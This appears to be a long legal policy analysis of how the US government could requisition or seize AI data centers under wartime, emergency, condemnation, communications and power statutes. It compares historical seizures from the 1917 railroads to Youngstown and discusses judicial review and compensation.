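Section 3816 covers any "plant, mine, or other facility" capable of producing the goods, without using the word "manufacture", and it treats a facility as capable if it is already "producing or furnishing" them. A data center is clearly a facility and a chip is clearly an article, so government lawyers could argue that a cloud company furnishes chips whenever it rents them out. The weakness of this argument is that the section concerns "prompt delivery", and a customer who rents a chip never receives it. The section also limits the government to running a seized facility for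 "the production of such articles or materials", which describes a mine or a factory better than a rental business.

Section 82 has the most promising definition, under which a "factory" includes a building used for "manufacture, assembling, construction, or any process". Running calculations on data is a process in ordinary modern English. But Congress was almost certainly thinking of industrial processes in 1917, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the other items. The paragraph on taking over "any factory" doesn't mention ships or war material, unlike the three paragraphs before it. The government could argue that Congress left them out deliberately, and an owner could answer that the whole section is about military supplies.

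The wording of sections 4882 and 3816 seems to favor the owner of a data center, while section 82 could go either way. All three laws fit a factory that makes chips or assembles servers much better than they fit a data center. A president could order AI servers from an assembler, take over its plant if it refused, and install the servers in a government building. This would avoid the argument about compute, but it would probably take months, leaving the government without a cluster in the meantime.

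### When a company has to refuse first

Under section 4882, the government could not seize a cloud company's data center if the company accepted the government's order and handed over the requested chips, even if officials wanted the building itself. The threat of seizure therefore gives the company a reason to comply.

Section 3816 is harsher because it applies to a company that "refuses or fails" to fill an order. The president determines whether the company has delivered as soon as possible, so an operator that was willing but slow could lose possession of its data center. Section 3816 has no equivalent of the Commerce Department rule that requires suppliers to reject delivery dates they can't meet.

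A company's refusal of an order issued only under the Defense Production Act would not justify a seizure. Sections 4882 and 3816 each allow possession only after a company defies an order under that same section, and the government must tell the company when it is using section 3816. An official who wanted to keep the option of seizure would therefore have to issue the original order under one of these sections.

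During a war, the broadest paragraph of section 82 lets the president seize a facility even if there has been no order, contract or refusal. The president could take one hall of a data center and leave the rest to its operator. But none of the three laws requires the staff to stay, and section 3816 expressly keeps federal and state employment standards in force at a seized facility.

### The 60-day wait and *INS v. Chadha*

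In 1973 Congress limited large orders under section 3816. If an order requires payments of more than $25 million, the president must notify the Armed Services committees of both houses and wait for 60 days of continuous session. Recesses of more than three days don't count, so the wait could last well over two months. Under the statute, either house can block the order during that time by passing a resolution.

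Most orders for a large amount of compute would exceed the $25 million limit. The hypothetical Pentagon order for 20,000 chips for 60 days would cost more than three times that amount, and $25 million would cover just over 17 days. Officials could try splitting the work into four smaller orders, because the limit applies to each order separately, but a court might well treat the four as one.

The power of a single house to block an order is almost certainly invalid. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House of Representatives could not, by its own vote alone, overturn the attorney general's decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president for signature or veto.

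It is less certain what would happen to the rest of the 1973 limit:

- The notice and the 60-day wait could survive without the veto. Congress would then have time to pass an ordinary law against the order, which the president could veto.
- The whole limit could fall, leaving the president free to place large orders at once.
- The power to place large orders could itself fall, on the theory that Congress would not have allowed them without a veto.

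The third outcome is hard to defend, because presidents had the ordering power for 25 years before Congress added the veto. The first seems most likely, because the Court in *Chadha* distinguished vetoes from rules that make officials report to Congress and wait, which it had accepted before. A president in a hurry would therefore have reason to prefer section 4882, which has no waiting period, if he could say that war was imminent.

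### Taking the land by court order

Condemnation doesn't require a war, an emergency or a refusal. Under 40 U.S.C. 3113, a federal official who has authority to acquire real estate for a public use can ask the Justice Department to condemn it. The attorney general must then start court proceedings within 30 days. The authority to acquire the property must come from another law, so section 3113 doesn't by itself let an agency acquire a data center.

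The government can take ownership almost immediately through a declaration of taking. This filing identifies the land, the interest the government wants, the public use and the legal authority, and it estimates just compensation. Under the U.S. Code, title passes to the government once it files the declaration and deposits the estimated sum with the court, and an appeal doesn't delay the transfer. The court determines the final price later. A federal district court in New York confirmed in *United States v. Certain Lands, Etc* (1941) that the government didn't have to wait for the final judgment.

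Ownership doesn't give the government immediate control, however. The judge may decide when the occupants have to leave and on what terms, so the government could own a data center while the operator's staff still held the keys to the building and the passwords to the machines.

The deposit would probably be billions of dollars for the first phase of Abilene, even without the chips. The agency's head must also believe that the final award will probably stay within any price limit Congress has set. The government could reduce the cost by taking a smaller interest, such as a lease for a few years. The judge can make orders about liens and rents, which would matter to the banks that financed the site.

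The main obstacle is that a declaration of taking covers "land, or an easement or right of way in land". Land normally includes buildings and fixtures, meaning equipment attached so firmly that the law treats it as part of the building. Substations and cooling plants would probably qualify. Servers are more doubtful because they slide out of their racks, are replaced every few years, and may not belong to the building's owner. The government could argue that the building and the cluster form one machine because the hall was designed around the servers and its coolant pipes connect to them. That argument supports taking the pipes more strongly than taking the chips, and no court is known to have applied it to an AI cluster.

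If servers don't count as fixtures, the company that owns them could presumably remove them. The government would then have a building with a large electricity supply but no chips, and the company would need somewhere else to run its servers. Both would have a reason to negotiate, and the judge's deadline for leaving the building could determine which had the stronger bargaining position.

### What a declared national emergency adds

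None of the powers described so far depends on a declaration of national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency without asking Congress, but he must specify which statutes he intends to use, and he gets only the emergency powers they provide. The declaration lasts a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but it changed the rule after *Chadha*.

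Declaring a national emergency lets the president use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions. The threat must be unusual and extraordinary and come at least in substantial part from abroad, according to the U.S. Code's *Unusual and extraordinary threat* section. A fear that an American company was about to build a dangerous model would not meet that test unless the government could identify a foreign source of the danger.

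Most of IEEPA's powers concern property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the president block, regulate or compel dealings in such property. He could use it to cut off a Chinese company's access to rented American chips. He might also argue that a foreign fund's small stake in a data center allowed him to "direct and compel" the use of the whole cluster. The wording allows this argument, but an owner could respond that Congress put confiscation in a separate paragraph with much stricter conditions.

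The president can confiscate property under this section only during armed hostilities that involve the United States, or after a foreign state or its citizens have attacked the country. Even then, he can take only the property of foreign people, organizations or countries that he determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. The section does not provide for payment. On March 20, 2003, President George W. Bush used it to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American accounts, which the Treasury could take over without having to operate anything. The power would also cover a data center that belonged to an enemy state's company, but not a site such as Abilene, because its main companies are American.

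### Communications links

Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president emergency powers over communications. The president can close or control radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but must proclaim a war or a threat of war to use the powers over wire communication, which includes the fiber-optic cables that carry most data center traffic. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers more generally, as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency". Some people read the section as an internet "kill switch", according to the fact-checking site Gigafact, and a bipartisan group of senators has proposed amending it.

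Congress added the power over wire systems in January 1942. According to the congressional report on the bill, the president could take possession of wire and radio systems during the First World War, but that authority was no longer in force. The 1942 power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

The government would have a good case for treating a data center's cables and routers as wire communication facilities, but a much weaker one for the AI chips, which mainly perform calculations. Closing the outside connections would cut off users and remote staff and interrupt any training run spread across several sites, though a run inside one building could continue. If the government took control of the connections instead, it could stop anyone from sending a model's weights out over the network, but it would gain no computing power.

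Owners are entitled to just compensation for government use or control. An owner who disputes the president's figure gets 75% of it up front and can sue for more, whereas section 82 allows only 50%. A company that disobeys faces a fine of $5,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. The maximum prison term rises to 20 years for anyone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

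### Emergency electricity orders

In January 2026 the federal government ordered data centers to make their backup generators available to the electricity grid. It used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity. He can do so during a war, or when he finds a power shortage or other grid emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led to such orders, mostly storms and heat waves, but says that using customers' own generators seems to be new.

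On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he was prepared to issue these orders. The first went to the Texas grid operator on January 24, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later the department issued orders for the Carolinas and for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the orders could force data centers onto diesel power.

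The order for the Carolinas, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07*, let the utility Duke Energy direct generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort before or during forced power cuts. The generators had to run if Duke directed it. The order lasted about four days, exempted hospitals, defense sites and other critical facilities, and allowed costs to be recovered through electricity rates. Wright cited the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared a year earlier, but the legal basis was his own finding of a shortage under section 202(c).

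The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists several more orders covering backup generators, the latest in October. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much customers ran their generators, although the American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generation was in use in Florida in February.

These orders left the chips with their operators. A data center with enough backup power could keep computing throughout. However, in June PJM asked the department to clarify that utilities could disconnect large customers from the grid to help bring backup generators online. A disconnected data center without enough power of its own would have to shut down some machines, so an electricity order could interrupt a training run as a side effect.

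Using section 202(c) to stop a run deliberately would be harder to defend. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down an order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the law covers only risks to the grid's reliability that require an immediate response from the Energy Department. An order to run generators during a storm meets that standard, but an order to cut off a data center because of what its model might do would not, unless the model threatened the grid itself. The department might have more freedom during a war, which is a separate ground for using the law.

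### State governors

State emergency laws can be much broader than federal ones. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor "commandeer or utilize" private property and personnel that he considers necessary during a state of emergency or a war emergency. The state must pay reasonable value for them. The Act's examples of emergencies include cyberterrorism and severe energy shortages, as well as fires, floods and epidemics.

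The California law's wording covers the servers as well as the building, because it doesn't require a factory, a product or a refused order. It also covers personnel, so a governor could use it to get engineers to run a cluster, though anyone forced to work could raise constitutional objections. The California governor's authority stops at the state line, so it doesn't reach Abilene, Texas, but the Texas governor has a similar power over private property during a disaster.

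Federal law can override a governor's order. During California's electricity crisis in 2001, Governor Gray Davis commandeered power supply contracts, and a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Power Act prevented him from doing so. If a governor commandeered chips that the Pentagon had already reserved with a priority order, the Pentagon would probably win.

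## How did past US seizures and wartime orders work in practice?

When American presidents have taken over private businesses, they have usually gained formal control within days, and most of the existing managers have stayed. President Wilson took over the railroads in 1917 and the telephone and telegraph lines in 1918 this way, and President Roosevelt did much the same at dozens of plants during the Second World War. The most famous exception was Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer whose chairman resisted until soldiers carried him out of his office. In 2020 the government used a priority order to get ventilators from General Motors (GM) without taking over the company.

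### The railroads, 1917–1920

In the autumn of 1917, war freight bound for Atlantic ports jammed the railroads of the eastern United States. In late November the railroads' own joint committee, the Railroads' War Board, ordered the companies to pool locomotives, freight cars, terminals and track everywhere east of Chicago, according to Financial History (2024). A week later the federal railroad regulator told Congress that voluntary measures would probably never be enough. It recommended either suspending most antitrust laws so that the railroads could operate as one system, or having the federal government take them over.

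AI companies that wanted to pool their compute might face the same antitrust problem. Title VII of the Defense Production Act now offers a possible way around it by allowing voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise raise antitrust concerns (Cecire, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*, 2025).

Wilson chose the takeover and signed the order on December 26, 1917. It took effect at noon two days later. He acted under a clause in the Army's 1916 budget law that let the president take any transportation system in time of war and exclude other traffic as far as necessary. Congress had declared war on Germany in April, so the wartime condition was clearly met.

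Wilson (1917), in *A Proclamation*, put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge of the railroads. Every railroad legally counted as being in his possession from noon on December 28, so there was no physical handover. The companies' boards, officers and employees were to keep running the trains in their companies' names until McAdoo ordered otherwise, and the companies could keep paying their regular dividends. McAdoo's orders overrode those of federal and state regulators.

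This legal change did not end the congestion on the railroads. In mid-January 1918 the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days to save coal, partly because the railroads still couldn't deliver enough of it. In May McAdoo raised wages and relieved the railroad presidents of their operating duties. He put a federal manager in charge of each line, though many were senior officers of the same railroads.

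The federal administration also cut passenger services and ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 steam engines for a total of $380 million, according to *U.S. Government Takes Over Control of Nation's Railroads*. The owners got their railroads back in March 1920, about 26 months after the takeover and nearly 16 months after the fighting ended.

President Truman used the same 1916 clause to take the railroads again in May 1948, during a dispute with the railway unions. *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948) notes that the Second World War technically continued because the United States had not yet signed peace treaties with Germany and Japan. This precedent would help government lawyers argue for a broad reading of "time of war" in the surviving 1917 law on factories, although Truman relied on a war that Congress had declared.

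### The telephone and telegraph lines, 1918–1919

Congress passed a joint resolution on July 16, 1918, that let the president take over the country's telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems for the rest of the war. Wilson signed an order for the telephone and telegraph lines six days later, and the government took possession at midnight on July 31. The U.S. government's *A Proclamation* (1918) followed the railroad model by putting Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge while the companies' managers kept running the business.

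The reasons for this takeover were mixed. Robert Higgs of the Independent Institute lists the telegraph lines among the businesses that the government took because a threatened strike endangered war production. Burleson had also wanted to bring the telephone into the Post Office, as in Europe, since well before the war, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*.

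Any military benefit is hard to identify, because the fighting ended little more than three months after the government took over the telephone systems. The effect on prices is clearer. According to Purple Motes' *Government Takeover of All Telephone Systems*, Burleson introduced a nationwide charge for new connections about a month after taking control and raised long-distance rates by about 20% in January 1919. The companies gained revenue from charges that state regulators might have taken longer to approve.

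Federal control did not secure the workers' cooperation either. In April 1919, thousands of telephone operators in New England walked out and shut down service in most of the region for nearly a week. They returned after winning a raise. The government gave the lines back at the end of July 1919, after exactly a year of control.

### Plant seizures in the Second World War

*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures of companies in labor disputes during World War II. EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court* gives a total of more than fifty domestic property seizures under wartime statutes. The two figures may not count the same things, so subtracting one from the other does not give a reliable number of seizures with other causes. But labor disputes clearly explain the great majority, and seizures of companies that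 refused to supply the government must have been rare. In one of the few seizures with a different cause, the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical in April 1942 because the company was managing its aircraft production badly, and replaced its managers.

Some of these labor disputes were strikes. In others, the workers were willing to keep working, but the employer had defied the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime disputes. The seizures continued after the war, and Higgs counts 28 between April 1945 and August 1946.

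The earlier seizures relied on the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, a predecessor of what is now 50 U.S.C. 3816. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act (the Smith–Connally Act), which gave the president clearer power to seize plants useful to the war effort when a labor dispute threatened production. Congress let this act expire after the war, so a president who faced a walkout at a data center today would have a weaker legal basis than Roosevelt did, and would probably have to argue that the company had failed to fill a government order.

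Government control of most seized plants was nominal, according to Willcox and Landis. The government often appointed the company's president or another executive to manage the plant for it. A flag, some placards and a few officers marked the takeover. Existing contracts stayed in force, owners generally kept the profits, and strikers almost always went back to work. The government could prosecute people who organized a strike at a seized plant, but individual workers could still quit.

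The Army had more trouble when a company's managers had caused the dispute. Air Associates, an aircraft parts company, refused to cooperate with federal mediators during a series of strikes in 1941. The War Department recommended seizure on October 30, the president signed the order within hours, and a colonel took possession the next morning, according to *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959). Production soon returned to normal. The company's board replaced the managers at the War Department's urging, and the Army left on December 29. Within three months the company had fallen behind again. It recovered only when the old managers regained control in April 1942, apparently because they knew how to run the plant.

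On August 19, 1942, Roosevelt ordered the Army to take the plants of the S. A. Woods Company, a Boston maker of artillery shells, after it rejected a War Labor Board order on union rights. There was no strike. The company's two top executives owned a controlling interest, so the Army could not expect the company's board to replace them. After more than a month without their cooperation, the Army decided to have the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery, run the plants. Murray stayed for almost three years, even after the Army could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere. A government that seized a data center from a hostile operator might similarly hire a rival cloud company, although the Army never used this method again.

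The government also seized businesses that made nothing important for the military. In November 1943 it took over a group of leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, after a dispute between two unions led to a strike. Some of their leather went into pocketbooks. The tanneries reopened two days after the Army took possession, with 82% of the workers present. An Army labor official wrote at the time that the government cared about this production only because it had to enforce its ban on wartime strikes.

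### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

Montgomery Ward had 600 stores, 78,000 employees and a large mail-order business. It sold about a fifth of the manufactured goods that American farmers bought. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated both unions and Roosevelt's economic policies. He refused to renew a union contract in Chicago or to obey the War Labor Board, and the workers went on strike on April 12, 1944.

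The Smith–Connally Act covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war. Montgomery Ward's lawyers argued that the act did not apply because the company's main business was unrelated to the war effort. Attorney General Francis Biddle replied that one division made military aircraft parts and that farmers depended on the rest of the company. He noted that Montgomery Ward had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies by describing itself as essential to the war. Biddle believed the president's constitutional powers would have justified the seizure even without the act.

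This argument resembles the one over whether a data center produces anything. A federal appeals court later accepted that "production" could include handling and transporting goods, but the Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the seizure had ended. Biddle's point about the priority ratings could matter to AI companies too. If they ask for help getting chips or electricity because their clusters are vital to national security, they will find it harder to deny that the clusters are vital when the government wants them.

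Roosevelt signed the first order on April 25. A Commerce Department official arrived at the Chicago headquarters the next morning, and a marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers later joined him. Avery still would not cooperate, so on April 27 Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building. A photograph of the scene appeared on front pages across the country, and about 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake.

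The government held the headquarters, but Avery kept managing most of the company by telephone, according to Waxman and Weitzman. Officials gave the business back less than two weeks after the seizure, once the workers had voted to keep their union. Avery again refused to extend the contract.

Another strike, in Detroit, led to a second seizure that December. The Army objected that running a retailer would divert troops and damage its reputation, but the White House had concluded that no other department could handle Avery. Roosevelt signed the order on December 27, and the Army began taking over properties in nine cities the next day.

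This time the Army went much further. It seized company records, dismissed store managers and senior supervisors, and took over sites that had no part in the dispute because the other sites couldn't operate without them. A court case over the legality of the seizure delayed the changes to working conditions until June 1945. By the time the Army left on October 18, it had put most of the union's demands into effect, according to Fairchild and Grossman. The Army had needed almost ten months to overcome the managers' resistance, though it had begun taking formal control in one day.

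President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2, and large-scale seizures lost their legal basis.

### The ventilator order to General Motors, 2020

On March 27, 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, President Trump told the health secretary to use the priority power in Title I of the Defense Production Act to make GM accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. The government did not take possession of a factory or appoint a manager.

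GM had already started a week earlier, when it announced a partnership with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker. By March 27 the two companies were preparing to use a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Ventec had a working design, and GM had the space, purchasing staff and experience of mass production. On April 8 the health department announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, with a priority rating under the Act. The first machines went to hospitals on April 17, and the companies completed the order around the start of September. By then the first wave had passed, and under the contract the ventilators went to the national stockpile.

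The order's contribution is hard to judge. It gave GM a stronger claim on scarce parts, but the partnership had already formed before the order was issued. The order's main value may have been to settle a slow contract negotiation. Cecire describes the pandemic response as the widest use of the Act since the Korean War, and judges the government's overall use of it inconsistent and unevenly coordinated.

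### How long control and output took

The table counts time from the day the president signed the order, except for the tanneries, where it counts from the day the dispute reached him.

| Case | Starting date | Time to formal control | Time to useful output | Length of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | December 26, 1917 | 2 days | Trains kept running, but severe congestion lasted for weeks | 26 months |
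| Telephone and telegraph | July 22, 1918 | 9 days | Service continued, with no clear military gain | 12 months |
| Air Associates | October 30, 1941 | 1 day | Normal production "within a short time" | 2 months |
| Salem tanneries | November 17, 1943 | 7 days | 9 days | A few weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, first seizure | April 25, 1944 | 1 to 2 days | No lasting settlement | Less than 2 weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, second seizure | December 27, 1944 | 1 day | Almost 10 months to put most of the union's demands into effect | Almost 10 months |
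| General Motors | March 27, 2020 | None taken; contract announced after 12 days | 21 days for the first ventilators, about 5 months for all 30,000 | None |

These times make the process look faster than it was, because the government had usually spent months trying milder measures first. The War Labor Board had been handling the Woods dispute for about three months before the seizure, and the railroads had tried pooling their equipment. Officials had time to learn about each business and prepare the documents. In a sudden AI emergency, the president could sign an order just as quickly, but the officials carrying it out might know much less about the data center.

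### Managers, workers and output

Existing managers stayed on at the railroads, the telephone companies and most of the seized wartime plants. They lost their positions mainly where they had caused the seizure, as at Air Associates, Woods, Brewster and Montgomery Ward. The railroad presidents are a partial exception, because McAdoo removed them from operations five months into the takeover, though they had not provoked it.

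Two of the three surviving plant seizure laws apply only after a company has refused or failed to fill an order. A president who used either law to seize a data center would often be dealing with unwilling managers, so Woods and Montgomery Ward are probably better guides than the railroads. An operator that tried to comply but missed a deadline might behave more like a typical wartime plant.

Output recovered fastest where the workers already knew the job and agreed to do it, most clearly at the tanneries. The New England telephone strike and the 1945 anthracite coal miners' strike are exceptions to the idea that workers return once the government takes over. Willcox and Landis identify the coal strike as the only wartime case in which strikers stayed out after a seizure. Woods is a different kind of exception because production there had never stopped.

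Threatening men with the draft was a poor way to get them to do war work. In December 1944 the government ordered draft boards to induct men under 38 who weren't in essential work or had left it without permission. The Army planned to send them back to war industries. Colonel Ralph Gow, who directed the Army's industrial personnel office, objected that men drafted for refusing to work were unlikely to become willing workers. Fairchild and Grossman report that none of the more than 12,000 men drafted this way returned to industry, though another historian they cite believed that most did. Engineers who can find well-paid work elsewhere would be at least as hard to compel, and could take much longer to replace than factory workers.

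Most of these seizures were meant to keep a business doing what it already did. GM had to make a new product, and it did so quickly because Ventec supplied the design. A cluster falls between these cases because its chips can run a new program without being rebuilt, but someone still has to supply the program.

### Where the comparison with AI clusters fails

A seized factory could usually keep serving its existing customers, and wartime orders left their contracts in force. But the government would often want a computing cluster for itself, which would displace the tenants. The railroads are the closest precedent, because Wilson could exclude civilian freight to make room for troops and weapons. A shipper who lost a freight car could try to send the same goods a week later, though, while an AI company might have a multi-year lease, an unfinished training run on the machines and millions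 of users who depended on them.

Remote administration is a larger difference. Avery needed a telephone and loyal subordinates to keep managing Montgomery Ward from outside the building. A cloud company's engineers can run a data center from another state or country, and they could lock out officials standing next to the servers. They might also delete or encrypt files before anyone cut the connection. But if the company cooperated, a few engineers with the right credentials could give the government access to several sites, and it wouldn't need to send soldiers to any of them.

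Finally, AI chips lose value much faster than railroads or telephone lines. Wilson's proclamation offered the railroads annual payments based on their earlier income, plus depreciation and maintenance, and much of their track and equipment had decades of use left. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years, and better chips arrive well before then. If the government kept a new cluster for as long as it kept the Woods plants, the owner would get back machines that had lost perhaps half their accounting value and possibly more of their market value. A ten-month delay, like the one at Montgomery Ward, would also use up much of the period in which the government could expect the cluster to be among the best available.

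## What can courts stop, and what must the government pay?

If a president seized a data center without legal authority, a court could order the government to give it back. If he had the authority, the owner would normally get money instead. The leading case on presidential seizures concerns steel mills in 1952. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs suggests that a president would also risk losing in court if he claimed a large new economic power under an old law. Under the wartime cases, owners have a much stronger claim to payment than their customers, who may get nothing.

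### Truman and the steel mills

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) arose from a wage dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

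The companies obeyed under protest and sued. One federal judge refused to halt the seizure on April 9. Twenty-two days after Truman's order, on April 30, another judge issued an injunction against the seizure, but an appeals court suspended it the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to take the case and scheduled argument for May 12. It ruled 6 to 3 for the companies on June 2, which was 55 days after the seizure.

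Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to seize property has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted it wasn't relying on any statute. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition title at the time, but government lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress could have authorized the seizure, but in 1947 it had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. Black concluded that the president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

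The justices disagreed about what a president could do in a worse emergency. Harold Burton, who was in the majority, said the case was not comparable to an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and he did not decide what powers a president would have in those situations. Tom Clark thought presidents had extensive powers of their own in a grave emergency, but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for it. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure because Congress had approved enormous defense programs that couldn't continue without steel. A president who wanted compute for military AI programs could make nearly the same argument, although it didn't persuade the majority.

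### Justice Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

A president has the most power when acting with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", and that anyone who attacked it would carry a heavy burden. If war were imminent and a cloud company refused a valid military order, a seizure of its data center under 10 U.S.C. 4882 would fall into this category, provided that the law covers data centers.

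Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. For example, a president might order a cloud company, without citing any statute, to lend a few thousand chips for two days to people defending hospitals against a cyberattack. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress had never considered the question. But Jackson excluded the steel seizure from this category, because Congress had already passed several laws on when the government could take industrial property. Some of those laws are still in force, and a data center owner could cite them too.

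A president has the least power when acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and Justice Jackson placed Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this category. Seizing a data center to break a strike by its technicians would probably fall in the same category. So would a seizure under 50 U.S.C. 3816 if the president had never placed the order that the section requires. An owner might also cite the repeal of the Defense Production Act's requisition title, but that title had long been disused, so its repeal is weaker evidence of what Congress wanted than the 1947 vote.

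Under these categories, the president's power to seize data centers depends heavily on how a court reads the statute. If the court decides that a seizure law covers data centers, he is in the strongest category. If it decides that Congress meant only factories, he may be in the weakest, because a judge could conclude that Congress had chosen which kinds of property he could take.

### How clearly Congress has to speak

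Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to be clear when it gives the executive branch a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used this reasoning to reject a vaccine-or-testing rule for 84 million workers in 2022 and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt in 2023. In each case, the wording of the law might have covered the policy, but the Court doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power in such vague terms.

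The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar skepticism to an emergency law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, which lets the president "regulate" importation. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6 to 3 that the power to regulate importation did not include the power to impose tariffs. The law lists nine things a president may do, and raising revenue is not among them. No president had used it for tariffs in almost fifty years.

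Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. This may be why *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the doctrine as more tenuous after the ruling, even though the president lost.

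The ruling most weakens the theory that a foreign fund's small stake in an American cluster lets the government run the cluster under IEEPA. That theory depends on "direct" and "compel", two of the nine verbs that, according to the majority, describe ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. Operating a Texas data center for the Pentagon fits neither description well.

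The major questions doctrine also makes the 1917 law on factories riskier to use. An owner could argue that "any process" is a vague phrase, that no president has used it on computers, and that a cluster costs billions of dollars. The amount at stake would matter, since in 2021 the Court treated a nearly $50 billion burden on landlords as a major question. Taking one data center hall for three months would cost far less than that, but pooling half the country's AI compute would probably cost far more. An ordinary priority order under the Defense Production Act should be safer, since the government has placed such orders for decades and the Act expressly covers services.

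### The argument that Congress meant to allow compulsion

Government lawyers would have a good answer to much of this. The seizure laws expressly allow the president to take possession of a plant, whereas the tariff law never mentioned tariffs. Congress wrote the seizure laws so that the government could override owners in a war, and it provided for payment because it expected owners to object. On this view, the only question left is whether a data center is the kind of property these laws cover, which is much narrower than whether the president has the power at all.

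Dissenting judges made a related argument in the tariff litigation. Judge Richard Taranto, writing for himself and three appeals court colleagues, called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", as The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* recounts. In the Supreme Court, Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the law lets a president block all imports from a country, so it would be odd if he couldn't impose a one-dollar tariff on them. A government lawyer could similarly argue that a law allowing the government to take an entire plant must allow it to take one hall.

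Kavanaugh also argued that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs. Roberts replied mainly that tariffs are a form of tax, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. He acknowledged that Congress may want to give presidents more flexibility in national security. Kavanaugh's two fellow dissenters agreed with him, and three justices in the majority declined to use the doctrine, so there may be no majority for applying it to a wartime seizure. A peacetime seizure meant to help one AI company catch up with another would be much easier to challenge in court.

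Judges would still have to interpret the words of the statute, and since 2024 they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a law is ambiguous. A broad purpose helps the government argue for a broad reading of a word such as "facility", but it helps less where the law limits a seized plant to producing "articles or materials", because Congress also chose that limit deliberately.

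### Paying for temporary use

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins that this rule protects movable property as well as land, so it would cover chips. Justice William Douglas wrote in the steel case that the government must pay even if it holds a plant "only for a week or a month". He argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

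Compensation for temporary use starts with market rent. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government took over a Chicago warehouse for about a year, while GM's lease had several more years to run. The government wanted to pay the rate for a long lease of an empty building. The Court held that the government owed the rent a short-term occupant would pay a tenant who had to move out and later return. GM could use its moving costs as evidence of that rent but couldn't claim them separately. The government also had to pay for any fixtures it destroyed or damaged. This suggests that the cost of moving customers' data and clearing the machines would raise the rent for a data center.

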